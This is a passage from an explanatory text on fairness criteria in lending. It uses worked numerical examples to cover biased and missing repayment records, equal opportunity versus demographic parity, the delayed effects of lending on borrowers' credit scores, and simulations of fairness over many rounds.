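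A lender can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but this introduces a new bias. If the model underestimates how many refused applicants in Group B would have repaid, the lender looks fairer to that group than it is. In Group B, 260 of the 700 refused applicants would have repaid. If the model predicts only 130, the true positive rate appears to be 270 out of 400, or 67.5%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 22 points to about 5.

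Valdrighi and colleagues show that the size of this distortion depends on the share of each group that the lender refuses, multiplied by the model's average error on those people. The comparison can therefore be distorted even when the average error is the same for both groups, if the lender refuses more of one group. To guarantee that the true gap is below some limit, the measured gap must be below half that limit, and the requirement for equal opportunity is stricter. Because the model's error on refused applicants is unknown, Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from people approved in earlier rounds, giving more weight to those who resemble the refused. Their method also encourages the lender to approve some applicants it is unsure about, to learn from them. In partly simulated environments, the method performed about as well as a system with access to every true outcome.

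### Unfairness that remains after adjustment

Lenders often test a new rule on people whom an older rule approved. The true positive rate in this data can be badly wrong, even when it is below 100%. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, study what happens when a lender adjusts its cut-offs to satisfy equal opportunity on this data and then applies them to everyone.

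Suppose past officers approved everyone in Group A's high and middle bands. In Group B, they approved everyone in the high band but only a random third of the middle band. The lender now plans to approve only the high band in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers on record, high band | 540 | 270 |
| Repayers on record, middle band | 180 | 60 |
| True positive rate on the records | 75.0% | 81.8% |
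| Actual true positive rate | 73.0% | 50.9% |

Group B's recorded true positive rate is 7 points higher than the other group's, but its actual rate is 22 points lower. To equalize the recorded rates at 75.0%, the lender would refuse 25 of the 300 people in Group B's high band. This would lower Group B's actual rate to 46.7% and widen the actual gap to 26 points.

Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". The officers gave loans to Group A's weaker applicants more readily than to Group B's, so the Group B repayers on record are unusually strong. They prove that if this selection raises one group's recorded true positive rate more than the other's at every cut-off in a range, any equal opportunity adjustment within that range will disadvantage the group the officers treated more harshly. In their own simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the disadvantaged group had fewer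 bank accounts and more late payments on average. Equalizing the recorded true positive rates at any value between 58% and 95% left that group with a lower actual rate.

Which group is harmed depends on how people were selected into the data. Using data on credit card holders, Kallus and Zhou removed the 10% with the lowest incomes and found that equal opportunity adjustments over a range of cut-offs would disadvantage people younger than about 32. When they instead removed the 10% with the lowest income per dependent, the adjustments disadvantaged older people. If selection depends only on group membership, no unfairness remains after the adjustment. For example, if officers turned away a random half of Group B, the group's recorded true positive rate would not change.

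A lender that has kept its refused applications can partly correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of people its officers rarely approved. In the example, each middle-band repayer from Group B would count as three, which lowers the group's recorded rate from 81.8% to 60.0%. That is still above the actual 50.9% because the officers approved no one in the low band, so there are no low-band outcomes to reweight. Reweighting also assumes that the officers relied only on information in the file. If they favoured applicants with savings that nobody recorded, the weights will be wrong.

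Kallus and Zhou found the same problem in records of people stopped by the New York police. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it to target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the data to match the city's population. The estimated share of innocent people targeted stayed at 11% for white residents but rose to 14% for Black, 15% for Black Hispanic and 20% for white Hispanic residents. These estimates assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people stopped resembled other residents in every other respect the model used, which is probably not quite true.

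### How equal opportunity can repair biased data

Fairness constraints can reduce a lender's profit, as the previous section described, but *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that they can also improve decisions if they stop a predictor from learning a bias in its training data.

In their model, Group B makes up a share *r* of the population. The best possible rule is the one that makes the fewest errors, so it approves people who are more likely than not to repay, whereas the lender in the main example requires a repayment chance above two-thirds. The rule approves the same share of each group. In each group, it is wrong about a share η of the people it approves and a share η of those it refuses, so the groups have equal base rates.

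Group A's records are correct. In Group B, each repayer's record stays in the data with probability β, and each record that stays is wrongly marked as a default with probability ν. Neither probability depends on how creditworthy the repayer looks.

Blum and Stangl illustrate the problem with η = 1/3, β = 1/3 and no mislabelling. Suppose each group has 900 people and the best rule approves half of each group. Of the 450 people it approves in Group B, 300 would repay and 150 would default. After two-thirds of the repayers disappear from the data, 100 repayers and 150 defaulters remain, so only 40% of these people appear to repay. Among the people the best rule refuses, only 50 of the 350 remaining appear to repay. A predictor trained to minimise errors will therefore refuse everyone in Group B.

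The table shows the number of errors each rule appears to make, first with these missing records and then with a different bias, in which no records are missing but a third of Group B's repayers are mislabelled. The last column shows the number of errors each rule would actually make.

| Rule | Apparent errors, two-thirds of B's repayers missing | Apparent errors, a third of B's repayers mislabelled | True errors |
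|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule in both groups | 500 | 650 | 600 |
| Best rule in A, refuse all of B | 450 | 600 | 750 |
| Refuse everyone | 600 | 750 | 900 |
| Approve everyone | 900 | 1,050 | 900 |

Under either bias, unconstrained training favors refusing everyone in Group B, which causes 150 more errors than the best rule when measured against true outcomes. Equal opportunity forbids this, because the true positive rate would be 67% in Group A and zero in Group B. It still allows the best rule, which approves two-thirds of the recorded repayers in each group because random losses do not change true positive rates. To refuse everyone in Group B, the lender would have to refuse everyone in Group A too, and Group A's correct records show that this would be a mistake.

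The proof compares the best rule with every other rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. Some of these rules refuse people whom the best rule approves and also approve people whom it refuses. Reversing both changes, in a proportion that keeps the true positive rate fixed, reduces the apparent errors. The remaining rules are either stricter than the best rule in both groups or more lenient in both. Apparent errors change linearly as a rule becomes stricter or more lenient, so the rule with the fewest must be the best rule, the rule that refuses everyone or the rule that approves everyone.

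The general theorem also allows defaulters' records to go missing. If β₊ and β₋ are the probabilities that a repayer's and a defaulter's record survives, training under equal opportunity recovers the best rule when:

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The upper inequality means that the best rule appears to make fewer errors than refusing everyone would, and the lower one means that it appears to make fewer than approving everyone would. In the illustration with η = β = 1/3, both inequalities hold as long as Group B is less than three-quarters of the population. If Group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, both hold no matter how many records are missing or mislabelled, as long as some correct ones remain.

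Equalized odds also recovers the best rule when only repayers' records are missing, because the false positive rate depends on defaulters, whose records are intact. It fails when repayers are mislabelled as defaulters. The best rule approves some of these people, so it appears to have a higher false positive rate in Group B and violates the criterion.

Blum and Stangl also consider reweighting Group B's recorded repayers until the group's repayment rate matches Group A's. This works when repayers are missing from the data or when they are mislabelled, but it can fail when several errors combine. Suppose 200 of 800 people in Group B would repay, the same share as in Group A, and the best rule identifies them perfectly. If two-thirds of the defaulters' records disappear and half the repayers are mislabelled, the data contain 100 recorded repayers among 400 people. That is still a quarter, so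 reweighting changes nothing. But half of the people who should be approved are recorded as defaulters, and with slightly more mislabelling the predictor would refuse everyone in Group B.

### Demographic parity in the same model

Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity cannot recover the best rule under either kind of bias. In their example of missing records, half of each group would repay, and the best rule approves exactly those people. If half of Group B's repayers are missing from the data, this rule approves half of Group A but only a third of the people remaining in Group B. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates, so it rules out the best rule when measured on these data.

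The resulting loss of accuracy may be small. With 900 people per group and η and β of 1/3, the best rule approves 50% of Group A and 42% of Group B's surviving records. A rule trained under demographic parity would approve 42% of each, refusing 75 people in Group A whom the best rule approves. It would make 625 errors against the true outcomes, compared with 600 for the best rule and 750 for a rule trained without constraints, so demographic parity would remove most of the errors that unconstrained training adds.

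When some repayers are mislabelled as defaulters, nobody is removed from the data, so the best rule in Blum and Stangl's model still approves the same share of each group and satisfies demographic parity. This contradicts their claim that demographic parity has similar limitations in this case.

We still need to check whether training under demographic parity would choose that rule. Demographic parity requires a rule to approve the same share *s* of both groups. Of the people in Group B whom the best rule approves, a share (1 − η)(1 − ν) appear in the records as repayers. Of those it refuses, the share is η(1 − ν), which is smaller because η is below 1/2. For any *s*, training will therefore approve people whom the best rule approves before those it refuses. As *s* rises, the apparent errors change at one constant rate until *s* reaches the share that the best rule approves, and at another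 after that, so the minimum is again at the best rule, at refusing everyone or at approving everyone.

These three rules satisfy both criteria, so the comparisons between them are the same as for equal opportunity. With no missing records, β₊ and β₋ are 1 and the theorem's two inequalities become:

(1 − 2η) − 2*r*ν(1 − η) > 0

(1 − 2η) + 2*r*νη > 0

The lower one always holds when η is below 1/2. The upper one holds when *r*ν is less than (1 − 2η) ÷ [2(1 − η)]. If η is 1/3 and Group B is half the population, both criteria recover the best rule as long as fewer than half of Group B's repayers are mislabelled. In the table above, a third are mislabelled, and the best rule makes 650 apparent errors, compared with 750 for refusing everyone.

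Sharma and Deshpande prove a theorem for demographic parity that reduces to the same two inequalities when no records are missing. Their theorem is also meant to cover missing records, but its proof assumes that the bias leaves approval rates unchanged, which is false when repayers' records are missing. Blum and Stangl's example of a perfect rule meets the theorem's conditions, but demographic parity still rules out the best decisions.

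A lender may be able to avoid this problem, because it usually keeps applications even when it doesn't know the outcomes. If it measured approval rates on all applications and used the incomplete outcomes only to count errors, the best rule would again satisfy demographic parity. By the argument above, when the only bias is missing repayers, demographic parity would then recover the best rule under the same condition as equal opportunity.

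A lender can approve the correct share of a group and still pass over the applicants most likely to repay. Suppose officers in the main lending example wrongly recorded two-thirds of the repayers in Group B's high band as defaulters. Only 30% of that band would appear to repay, compared with 60% of the middle band. A lender that had to approve 300 people from Group B would choose them from the middle band, where 180 would repay, instead of the high band, where 270 would. Its approval rate would be the same either way.

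### Extensions to less tidy data

In Blum and Stangl's model, the best rule has the same error rate, η, for everyone. Sharma and Deshpande let the error rate vary from person to person, as long as it never exceeds some limit below 50% and the base rates stay equal. With that limit in place of η, the same two inequalities guarantee that equal opportunity recovers the best rule. When the error rate is the same for everyone, the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient.

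They also prove a result for any pattern of repayment, using a rule that can decline to decide uncertain cases. Suppose the rule decides only when an applicant's chance of repayment is at least 75% or at most 25%. If it satisfies equal opportunity among the applicants it decides on, and the two inequalities hold with η set to 25%, then training on the biased data leads to the same decisions for those applicants. Decisions for everyone else may differ.

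The main lending example does not meet this requirement. The rule would approve the high band, refuse the low band and leave the middle band undecided. Among repayers who receive a decision, it would approve 96% in Group A and 77% in Group B.

A further theorem applies to predictors of any form, including those too simple to represent the ideal rule. It requires the best available predictor to satisfy equal opportunity and to remain the best after small changes in the data. It also holds only under less bias, because repayers and defaulters must go missing at nearly the same rate. Sharma and Deshpande also consider bias that recurs in every round of data collection. If some of Group B's defaulters go missing each time, equal opportunity cannot recover the best rule in the long run.

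### When true repayment rates differ

All of these guarantees assume that the best rule satisfies the criterion when the records are correct. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but cite evidence that arrest rates for some crimes differ greatly between groups that commit them at similar rates. In the lending example, base rates differ and the most profitable rule violates both criteria even on correct data, so the lender cannot recover that rule by enforcing either one.

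A constraint may still help. The next table covers a hypothetical case in which officers misrecorded a random third of Group B's repayers and the lender's model can infer each applicant's group. Under each criterion, the lender chooses the permitted rule that looks most profitable on its records. The last column shows what the lender would actually earn.

| Method | Approved in A | Approved in B | True profit |
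|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 600 | 0 | 420 |
| Demographic parity | 300 | 300 | 420 |
| Equal opportunity | 419 | 300 | 503 |
| Reweighting B to A's repayment rate | 600 | 600 | 570 |
| Best decisions | 600 | 300 | 630 |

Both criteria restore loans to Group B's high band. But every loan to Group B appears to lose money in the false records, so the lender meets the criteria partly by making fewer loans to Group A. Equal opportunity still raises the true profit by 83. Under demographic parity, the gain from lending to Group B exactly offsets the loss from refusing 300 good applicants in Group A.

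Reweighting overcorrects by attributing the whole difference in recorded repayment to bias, although much of the difference is real. As a result, it approves Group B's middle band. In this example, that mistake costs less than the cuts in Group A because middle-band loans nearly break even, but it would cost more if defaults were more expensive.

The effect of false records also depends on whether they push a band's apparent repayment rate below the break-even point. If the officers had misrecorded only a fifth of Group B's repayers, 72% of its high band would still appear to repay. That is above the break-even point, so the lender would make the same decisions as with correct records, whether or not it applied either criterion.

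Unequal noise causes a similar problem. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) tests equalized odds in simulations with 30,000 training cases. When outcomes are harder to predict in one group than in the other, the best rule has different error rates in the two groups, so it no longer satisfies the criterion. When base rates differed by 20 points, varying the label bias among the minority group's positive cases affected how closely the trained model matched the best rule in the majority group as well as the minority.

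Other assumptions about the true outcomes suggest other corrections. *How to be fair?* (2024) describes the assumption that people with the same features have the same chance of a favourable outcome, whatever their group. Base rates may still differ under this assumption, because one group may have more people with favourable features. The assumption holds for the score bands in the lending example, where a model that cannot infer group makes the best decisions despite the false records. It would not hold if, for example, thin credit files made Group B's good applicants look like Group A's bad ones.

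### Tests with biased and corrected labels

Testing these ideas on real cases requires data with both the biased outcomes and the correct ones, and such datasets are rare. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, created one from school students' records by collecting decisions from people who turned out to be biased against men. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* explains that researchers had previously relied on simulated bias, which is unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions.

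*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compares methods for making predictors fairer, using a dataset of this kind with 856 students. The biased labels were people's guesses about how each student would do at school, and the corrected labels were the actual results. The researchers trained every predictor on the guesses. Fairer predictors were less accurate when tested against the guesses, as most earlier studies had found, but more accurate when tested against the actual results.

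The ranking of the methods also changed. Those that best balanced fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the actual results. A lender that chooses a method by testing on its own biased records could therefore pick one of the worst.

This evidence supports Blum and Stangl's general claim that a fairness constraint can improve decisions, but it comes from only one small education dataset. Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that the actual results may also contain some bias. They also tested five large census datasets, where stricter fairness limits generally reduced measured performance, but these datasets had no corrected labels, so it is unclear how much of that loss was real.

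A more direct approach is to model the errors in the records instead of choosing a fairness criterion. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer write down an assumption such as "officers rejected 10% of the people in poor neighbourhoods who could have repaid". A neural network predicts each person's true outcome, and a short program converts this into the outcome that the biased process would have recorded. Training adjusts the network until the converted predictions match the records. The developer can then remove the conversion and use the network's predictions directly. Adriaensen and colleagues report that this reduced bias in real tabular and image data.

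The developer must get the error rates from outside knowledge or from a small sample with both recorded and true labels. The developer cannot work them out from the training data, because a low recorded repayment rate could mean either that few people repay or that officers mislabelled many who do.

A rough estimate of the share of repayers who were misrecorded may be enough. In the lending example, officers misrecorded 33% of Group B's repayers. If the lender knows that the errors were random, any estimate of that share between 10% and 40% leads it to approve the high band and refuse the others, for the full profit of 630. With a lower estimate it would refuse everyone in Group B, and with a higher one it would also approve the middle band.

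## What happens to borrowers after the loans

Demographic parity and equal opportunity both treat approval as a benefit. Approval may not benefit a borrower who defaults, because a default lowers the borrower's credit score and makes the next loan harder to get. A rule that gives a disadvantaged group more loans can therefore leave the group with worse scores than before.

### Score changes in a one-step model

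Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when this happens. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises by a fixed amount after repayment and falls by a fixed amount after default. The scores of people the lender refuses stay the same. They judge a lending policy by how much it changes a group's mean score:

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the probability that the lender approves someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the average change in score for a person who gets the loan.

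Liu and colleagues assume that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. In the lending example, the score of a borrower who repays with probability p therefore changes by 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150 points on average. Borrowers in the high band gain 52.5 points on average, while those in the middle band lose 15 and those in the low band lose 105. Under the common cut-off, the lender approves the 300 people in Group B's high band, so the group's mean score rises by 300 × 52.5 ÷ 1,000, or about 15.8 points.

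Equal opportunity adds about 195 middle-band borrowers, who lose an average of 15 points. This cuts the group's average gain to 12.8 points. Demographic parity adds 300 middle-band borrowers and cuts the average gain to 11.3 points. If a default lowered a borrower's score by only 75 points, however, middle-band borrowers would gain an average of 15 points, and each additional loan to them would raise the group's average.

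### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues plot the change in a group's mean score against the share of the group that the lender approves, and call the result the outcome curve. A lender that approves people in order of score starts with the safest borrowers, so the curve usually rises at first. It peaks where the next borrower would neither gain nor lose on average, and then falls. The table gives five points on Group B's curve.

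| Whom the lender approves in Group B | Approval rate | Change in mean score, default costs 150 | Change in mean score, default costs 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| High band (common cut-off) | 30% | +15.8 | +18.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 49.5% | +12.8 | +20.9 |
| High and middle bands (demographic parity) | 60% | +11.3 | +22.5 |
| Everyone | 100% | −30.8 | +4.5 |

A policy causes active harm if the group's mean score falls, and relative harm if the group does worse than it would under a lender that maximized profit. With the larger penalty, both criteria cause relative harm to Group B but no active harm, which would begin at an approval rate of about 71%. With the smaller penalty, both criteria produce better outcomes than the common cut-off, and demographic parity produces the best. The ranking reverses when a default lowers a score by 112.5 points, because the scores of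 middle-band borrowers then stay the same on average.

Individual outcomes differ widely from the mean. Of the 195 people who get loans only under equal opportunity, about 117 repay and gain 75 points each, while the other 78 default. With the larger penalty, the defaulters' total losses exceed the repayers' total gains, even though most of the additional borrowers end up with higher scores.

The gap between the groups widens in every case. The lender approves the same 600 people in Group A under all three rules, so that group's mean rises by 31.5 points with the larger penalty and 36.0 with the smaller. With the smaller penalty, the gap grows by 18.0 points under the common cut-off and 13.5 under demographic parity.

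### When the criteria help and when they harm

Liu and colleagues assume that a lender is more cautious than the borrower's interest requires, meaning that any loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's score on average. A lender that maximizes profit then causes no active harm, because everyone it approves can expect to gain and so the group's mean score cannot fall. They consider the assumption reasonable because a lender risks the whole loan to earn the interest. It could fail for a mortgage lender that recovers most of its money by selling the house while the default stays on the borrower's record.

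In the example with the larger penalty, the lender and the borrower both break even at a two-thirds chance of repayment. The most profitable cut-off is therefore also the best one for Group B's mean score, and any change a fairness criterion makes to it would lower that score. With the smaller penalty, borrowers gain on average whenever their chance of repayment is above 50%. The lender still breaks even at two-thirds, so it rejects some people who would gain on average, and either criterion can raise the group's mean score by making it lend more.

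Liu and colleagues prove that each criterion can raise a group's mean score, leave it unchanged or lower it. The outcome depends partly on the groups' relative sizes. When a default costs the lender 4.6 times what a repaid loan earns, as in an earlier version of the example, the lender meets demographic parity by cutting approvals in Group A. If Group B made up less than about 26% of applicants, however, the lender would earn more by approving 60% of each group. A small disadvantaged group is therefore more likely to receive loans that its members cannot repay. If approving the disadvantaged group at the other group's most profitable rate would lower the disadvantaged group's mean score, demographic parity causes active harm whenever the disadvantaged group is small enough. Equal opportunity can cause harm in the same way.

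Equal opportunity sometimes avoids harm that demographic parity causes. Liu and colleagues prove this for two groups whose score distributions are identical except that one is shifted down by a fixed amount. They also assume that the chance of repayment rises linearly with score, and that approving everyone above the disadvantaged group's average would raise that group's mean score. For some group sizes, demographic parity then lowers the disadvantaged group's mean score while equal opportunity raises it. The reverse never happens under these conditions, but it can under others, so neither criterion is always better for borrowers.

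Equal opportunity can also lead a lender to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximized profit. This can happen when the group is split between people who are very likely to repay and people who are not. Suppose a group of 1,000 has half its members in the high band and half in the low band. In this group 55% would repay, compared with 74% in Group A, and the common cut-off approves 50%, compared with 60%. But the 500 people approved include 82% of the group's repayers, so its true positive rate is 82%, compared with 73% in Group A. If defaults cost the lender 4.6, the cheapest way to equalize the true positive rates is to refuse about 54 high-band applicants from the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity never has this effect on a group whose approval rate was already lower.

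### Underestimated borrowers

Both criteria are more likely to help when the lender underestimates a group's chances of repayment. Liu and colleagues prove that underestimation lowers the group's approval rate under profit maximization and demographic parity, and also under equal opportunity if the errors make the group's true positive rate look lower than it is. The approval rate is then further below the rate at which the outcome curve peaks, so the lender can approve more applicants before it does harm.

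In the earlier case of false records, the lender refused everyone in Group B, so the group's mean score does not change. Under either criterion, the lender approves the high band again, which raises the mean by 15.8 points even with the larger penalty. With correct records and the same penalty, both criteria left Group B worse off than the common cut-off did. Group A receives fewer loans, so its mean gain falls from 31.5 points to 22.0 under equal opportunity and 15.8 under demographic parity.

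### The simulation with real credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested the model on the 2003 TransUnion scores that Hardt and colleagues had used to estimate lenders' profits. They compared Black and white non-Hispanic people, who made up 18% and 82% of the simulated population, and estimated each group's chance of repayment at each score. Repayment again added 75 points and default subtracted 150.

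When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity caused active harm, meaning that the Black group's mean score fell. Equal opportunity and profit maximization had similar effects on that group's scores, and neither caused active harm. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, none of the policies caused active harm. A lender facing such large losses is much more cautious, so pressure to lend more is less likely to make it lend so much that borrowers are harmed.

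The simulation is weaker evidence of harm under demographic parity than it appears. Liu and colleagues chose the score changes of 75 and 150 points instead of estimating them from data, and the lending example shows how much can depend on that choice. The repayment rates are also pessimistic because the data count default on any account, not just the new loan, so the simulation probably exaggerates how many additional borrowers would be worse off.

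### What the model leaves out

The model covers a single round of lending. Liu and colleagues chose this because lenders usually redesign their systems after some time, and because general economic conditions may matter more than lending rules over longer periods.

The model also assumes that a refusal does no harm, but it can push someone towards a more expensive lender or leave them with a thin credit file that hurts their next application. The model can account for this harm by comparing the average result of getting the loan with the average result of being refused. With the larger penalty, a middle-band borrower in the example loses 15 points on average. If that person would lose more than 15 points after a refusal, the loan would be the better option, and both criteria would again do better than the common cut-off.

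A credit score is also a narrow measure of a borrower's well-being. A borrower may value the car or house bought with the loan more than the score. Most of the results would still hold for a broader measure, but a lender would have to know how loans affect it.

### Choosing loans by their effect on borrowers

Liu and colleagues argue that a lender that did know this could pursue good outcomes directly instead of using a fairness criterion. It would decide how much profit to give up, then raise the disadvantaged group's mean score as far as that budget allowed. The best rule is still a cut-off, which the lender lowers until it reaches the peak of the outcome curve or the budget runs out.

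In the lending example with the larger penalty, the lender would keep the common cut-off because that cut-off is already at the peak. With the smaller penalty and a budget of 30, the lender could approve 150 people from Group B's middle band, and the group's mean score would rise by 20.3 points instead of 18.0. A budget of 60 would be enough to approve the whole band, which would result in the same decisions as demographic parity. This approach does not account for how the other group fares, so it does not guarantee equality of any kind.

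*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for lenders that have records of outcomes, such as each applicant's savings rate two years after the decision, but no reliable model of them. The lender sets a target, for instance that the disadvantaged group's average savings rate must not fall below its level under the old rule. The algorithm uses part of the records to find an accurate new rule and the rest to test whether that rule meets the target. Because the records come from the old rule, the algorithm gives more weight to decisions that the new rule would make more often. If the old rule approved a certain kind of applicant a quarter of the time and the new one would do so half the time, each past approval of such an applicant counts twice.

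If the test does not give enough confidence, the algorithm returns no rule. The lender can set the permitted probability of a harmful result, for example 5%. But the guarantee holds only if the effects of loans have not changed since the lender collected the data, and data on long-term effects are necessarily old. The old rule must also have made every kind of decision at least occasionally. A lender that has never approved anyone in the low band cannot learn from its records how loans would affect those people.

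### Equal selection and the incentive to acquire skills

All of these methods treat applicants' chances of repayment as fixed. Economists studying employment have asked whether a rule that equalizes selection changes how many people become qualified.

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, model two groups of workers with the same distribution of training costs. Each worker decides whether to acquire a skill, and employers see only a noisy test result when choosing whom to promote. If employers expect few skilled workers in one group, they demand better results from it. Training is then less likely to lead to promotion for that group, so fewer of its members train, and the employers' belief comes true. Coate and Loury then require employers to promote the same share of each group, which is demographic parity.

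This can remove the stereotype, because workers who face a fairer standard have more reason to train. But it can also fail, leading to an outcome called a patronizing equilibrium. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of workers. Skilled workers pass the test half the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Unskilled workers fail seven times out of eight and otherwise get an unclear result. An employer gains 1 by promoting a skilled worker and loses 4 by promoting an unskilled one. Promotion is worth 0.8 to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

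In one possible equilibrium before the policy, employers promote majority workers with unclear test results but not minority workers with the same results, and 70% of the majority and 40% of the minority train. When employers have to promote equal shares of both groups, the most profitable way is to promote many minority workers, including more than half of those who fail the test. Training then makes less difference to minority workers' prospects, and the share of them who train falls to 30%. Employers promote 74% of each group, but the difference in skills is larger than before, and the minority would lose its gains if the policy ended.

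Coate and Loury show that equal promotion is certain to remove the stereotype if raising the standard always reduces the share of workers promoted, even after more of them train in response. As a rough guide, this is true when the test reveals little about skill, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker. They suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than pressuring employers.

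Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested the theory in a laboratory experiment and easily reproduced most features of the good equilibrium, but their results diverged from the patronizing one. This suggests that the patronizing equilibrium may be less likely than the theory implies, though a laboratory game is a poor substitute for decisions about years of education.

Hu and Chen (2017) are more optimistic in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*. They apply demographic parity only to entry-level jobs and let firms hire freely for permanent ones. In their model, training is cheaper for members of a group with a good reputation, meaning that many of its members perform well at work. Equal entry lets members of the disadvantaged group show what they can do, which improves the group's reputation and makes training cheaper for the next generation. The groups eventually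 become equal, and firms then hire equal shares without being required to.

Hu and Chen also prove that, as long as firms still need more skilled workers, this result is better for the disadvantaged group than hiring without regard to group, and no worse for the other group. They assume that the groups have equal natural ability and that reputation affects the cost of training. In their model, permanent jobs go only to people who have performed well, so people who had an easier start still have a reason to make an effort later.

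A lender's cut-off could affect behaviour in similar ways, although neither model is about credit. People who have no chance of a loan, or who are certain to get one, have little reason to build a good credit record. Demographic parity could therefore strengthen or weaken that incentive, depending on how strict the lender was before.

### Many rounds of lending

Researchers have also simulated lending over many rounds, with mixed results. In *Systemic Fairness* (2023), which simulates several lenders, the gap in true positive rates shrank steadily. Repayment improved borrowers' records and default damaged them, so lenders became better at recognizing good applicants. In Bansal's simulation, where the lender was losing money anyway, a fairness rule narrowed the approval gap over several lending cycles, but the disadvantaged group's credit scores barely improved with or without the rule. *FairSense*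 (2025) finds that long-term fairness depends on the lending rule together with other settings, such as the bank's payoffs.

The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. A lender can approve repayers from both groups at the same rate while one group grows much richer than the other. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, used US census data to create 12,000 simulated men and 12,000 simulated women, and let a lender learn from experience whom to approve. Borrowers who repaid became wealthier. People applied more often if their group was wealthier or had received more loans recently, so a group with many refusals gradually stopped applying.

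The table shows the results for a lender that took these reactions into account. The wealth gap is the difference in wealth between the average man and the average woman at the end.

| What the lender aimed for | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Profit and equal true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Profit and equal average wealth | 4.91 | 47 |

Equal opportunity made almost no difference to the wealth gap. The lender soon met the criterion and then behaved as if its only goal were profit. Men started out wealthier, and they ended up applying four times as often as women and receiving four times as many loans per person. The share of women receiving a loan in a given period peaked at 5% to 7% and later fell to 1.8%. The true positive rates did not show this because they covered only people who still applied. When the lender aimed for equal wealth,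 nearly everyone received a loan at some point, but the lender gave up about a third of its profit.

Palit and colleagues present this as the same delayed effect that Liu and colleagues described, but the mechanism is different. In Palit and colleagues' simulation, defaulting doesn't harm the borrower, so lending too much can hurt only the lender. This makes generous policies look better than they would in Liu and colleagues' model. Equal opportunity failed here because it did too little, not because it led to too many bad loans, as demographic parity did in the credit score simulation. Palit and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Alexander D'Amour and others in which equal opportunity harmed the disadvantaged group over many rounds, while profit maximization did not, even though the pool of applicants stayed the same.

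Real lenders also face selective labels. Valdrighi and colleagues tested their method for this problem in a lending simulation with credit scores from 1 to 10. A borrower's score rose by one after a repaid loan and fell by one after a default. A default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned. Each lender started with resources of 1,000.

| Lender | Gap in true positive rates (points) | Average resources |
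|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 38 | 1,625 |
| Three existing fairness methods | 30 to 41 | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| A fairness method that could see every true outcome | 5 | 1,157 |
| Valdrighi and colleagues' method | 3 | 1,246 |
| The same method, never approving the least promising applicants | 5 | 1,326 |

The existing methods did little or nothing to reduce the gap because they measured it only among approved borrowers. The new method nearly closed it, but the lender gained only about 40% as much as one that pursued only profit. The method succeeded partly by approving risky applicants to learn from them, and those who default bear some of the harm. With the last version in the table, which limits such experiments, the lender gained about half as much as the profit-only lender.

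A second simulation used data from Brazil's national school exam, with schools choosing students for a preparatory course instead of lenders choosing borrowers. The aim was for equal shares of two groups to be able to pass. The schools' decisions had less influence than the lenders' had. The method reduced the gap between the groups to 12 points, compared with 15 for a school that maximized only its own reward. Valdrighi and colleagues explain that students' chances depended heavily on where they started, which no admissions rule could change.

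## What each criterion assumes about justice

Even a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would approve a larger share of Group A than of Group B, because a larger share of Group A would repay. Whether that gap is unfair depends on why the groups differ and on whether a lender should make up for wrongs it did not commit, neither of which can be determined from repayment records.

### The case for each criterion

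Supporters of demographic parity ask why the groups' repayment records differ. If Group B repays less often because earlier discrimination left its members with less wealth, a lender that relies on repayment disadvantages them again for that discrimination. If the records understate how often Group B repays, the lender has even less reason to rely on those records. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends demographic parity when flawed or biased measurement makes the recorded outcome untrustworthy. In both cases, equal approval rates stop the recorded difference between the groups from deciding who gets credit.

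Supporters of equal opportunity argue that an applicant who would repay has met the main condition a lender can reasonably set, so their group should not affect their chances of getting a loan. Using the same cut-off for both groups does not meet this standard, because the lender refuses a larger share of repayers in Group B. The argument does not extend to applicants who would default.

### Two worldviews

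*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces disagreements about fairness to different beliefs about data. Its "construct space" contains the qualities a decision-maker would like to judge, such as an applicant's real ability to repay. The "observed space" contains what the decision-maker can measure, such as a credit score, and the "decision space" contains the resulting decisions. Nobody can see the construct space, so anyone who designs a fair rule has to make assumptions about it.

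One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get", which formally means that the distance between any two people in the observed space is close to their true distance. A lender who believes this can treat people fairly by making similar decisions about applicants with similar records.

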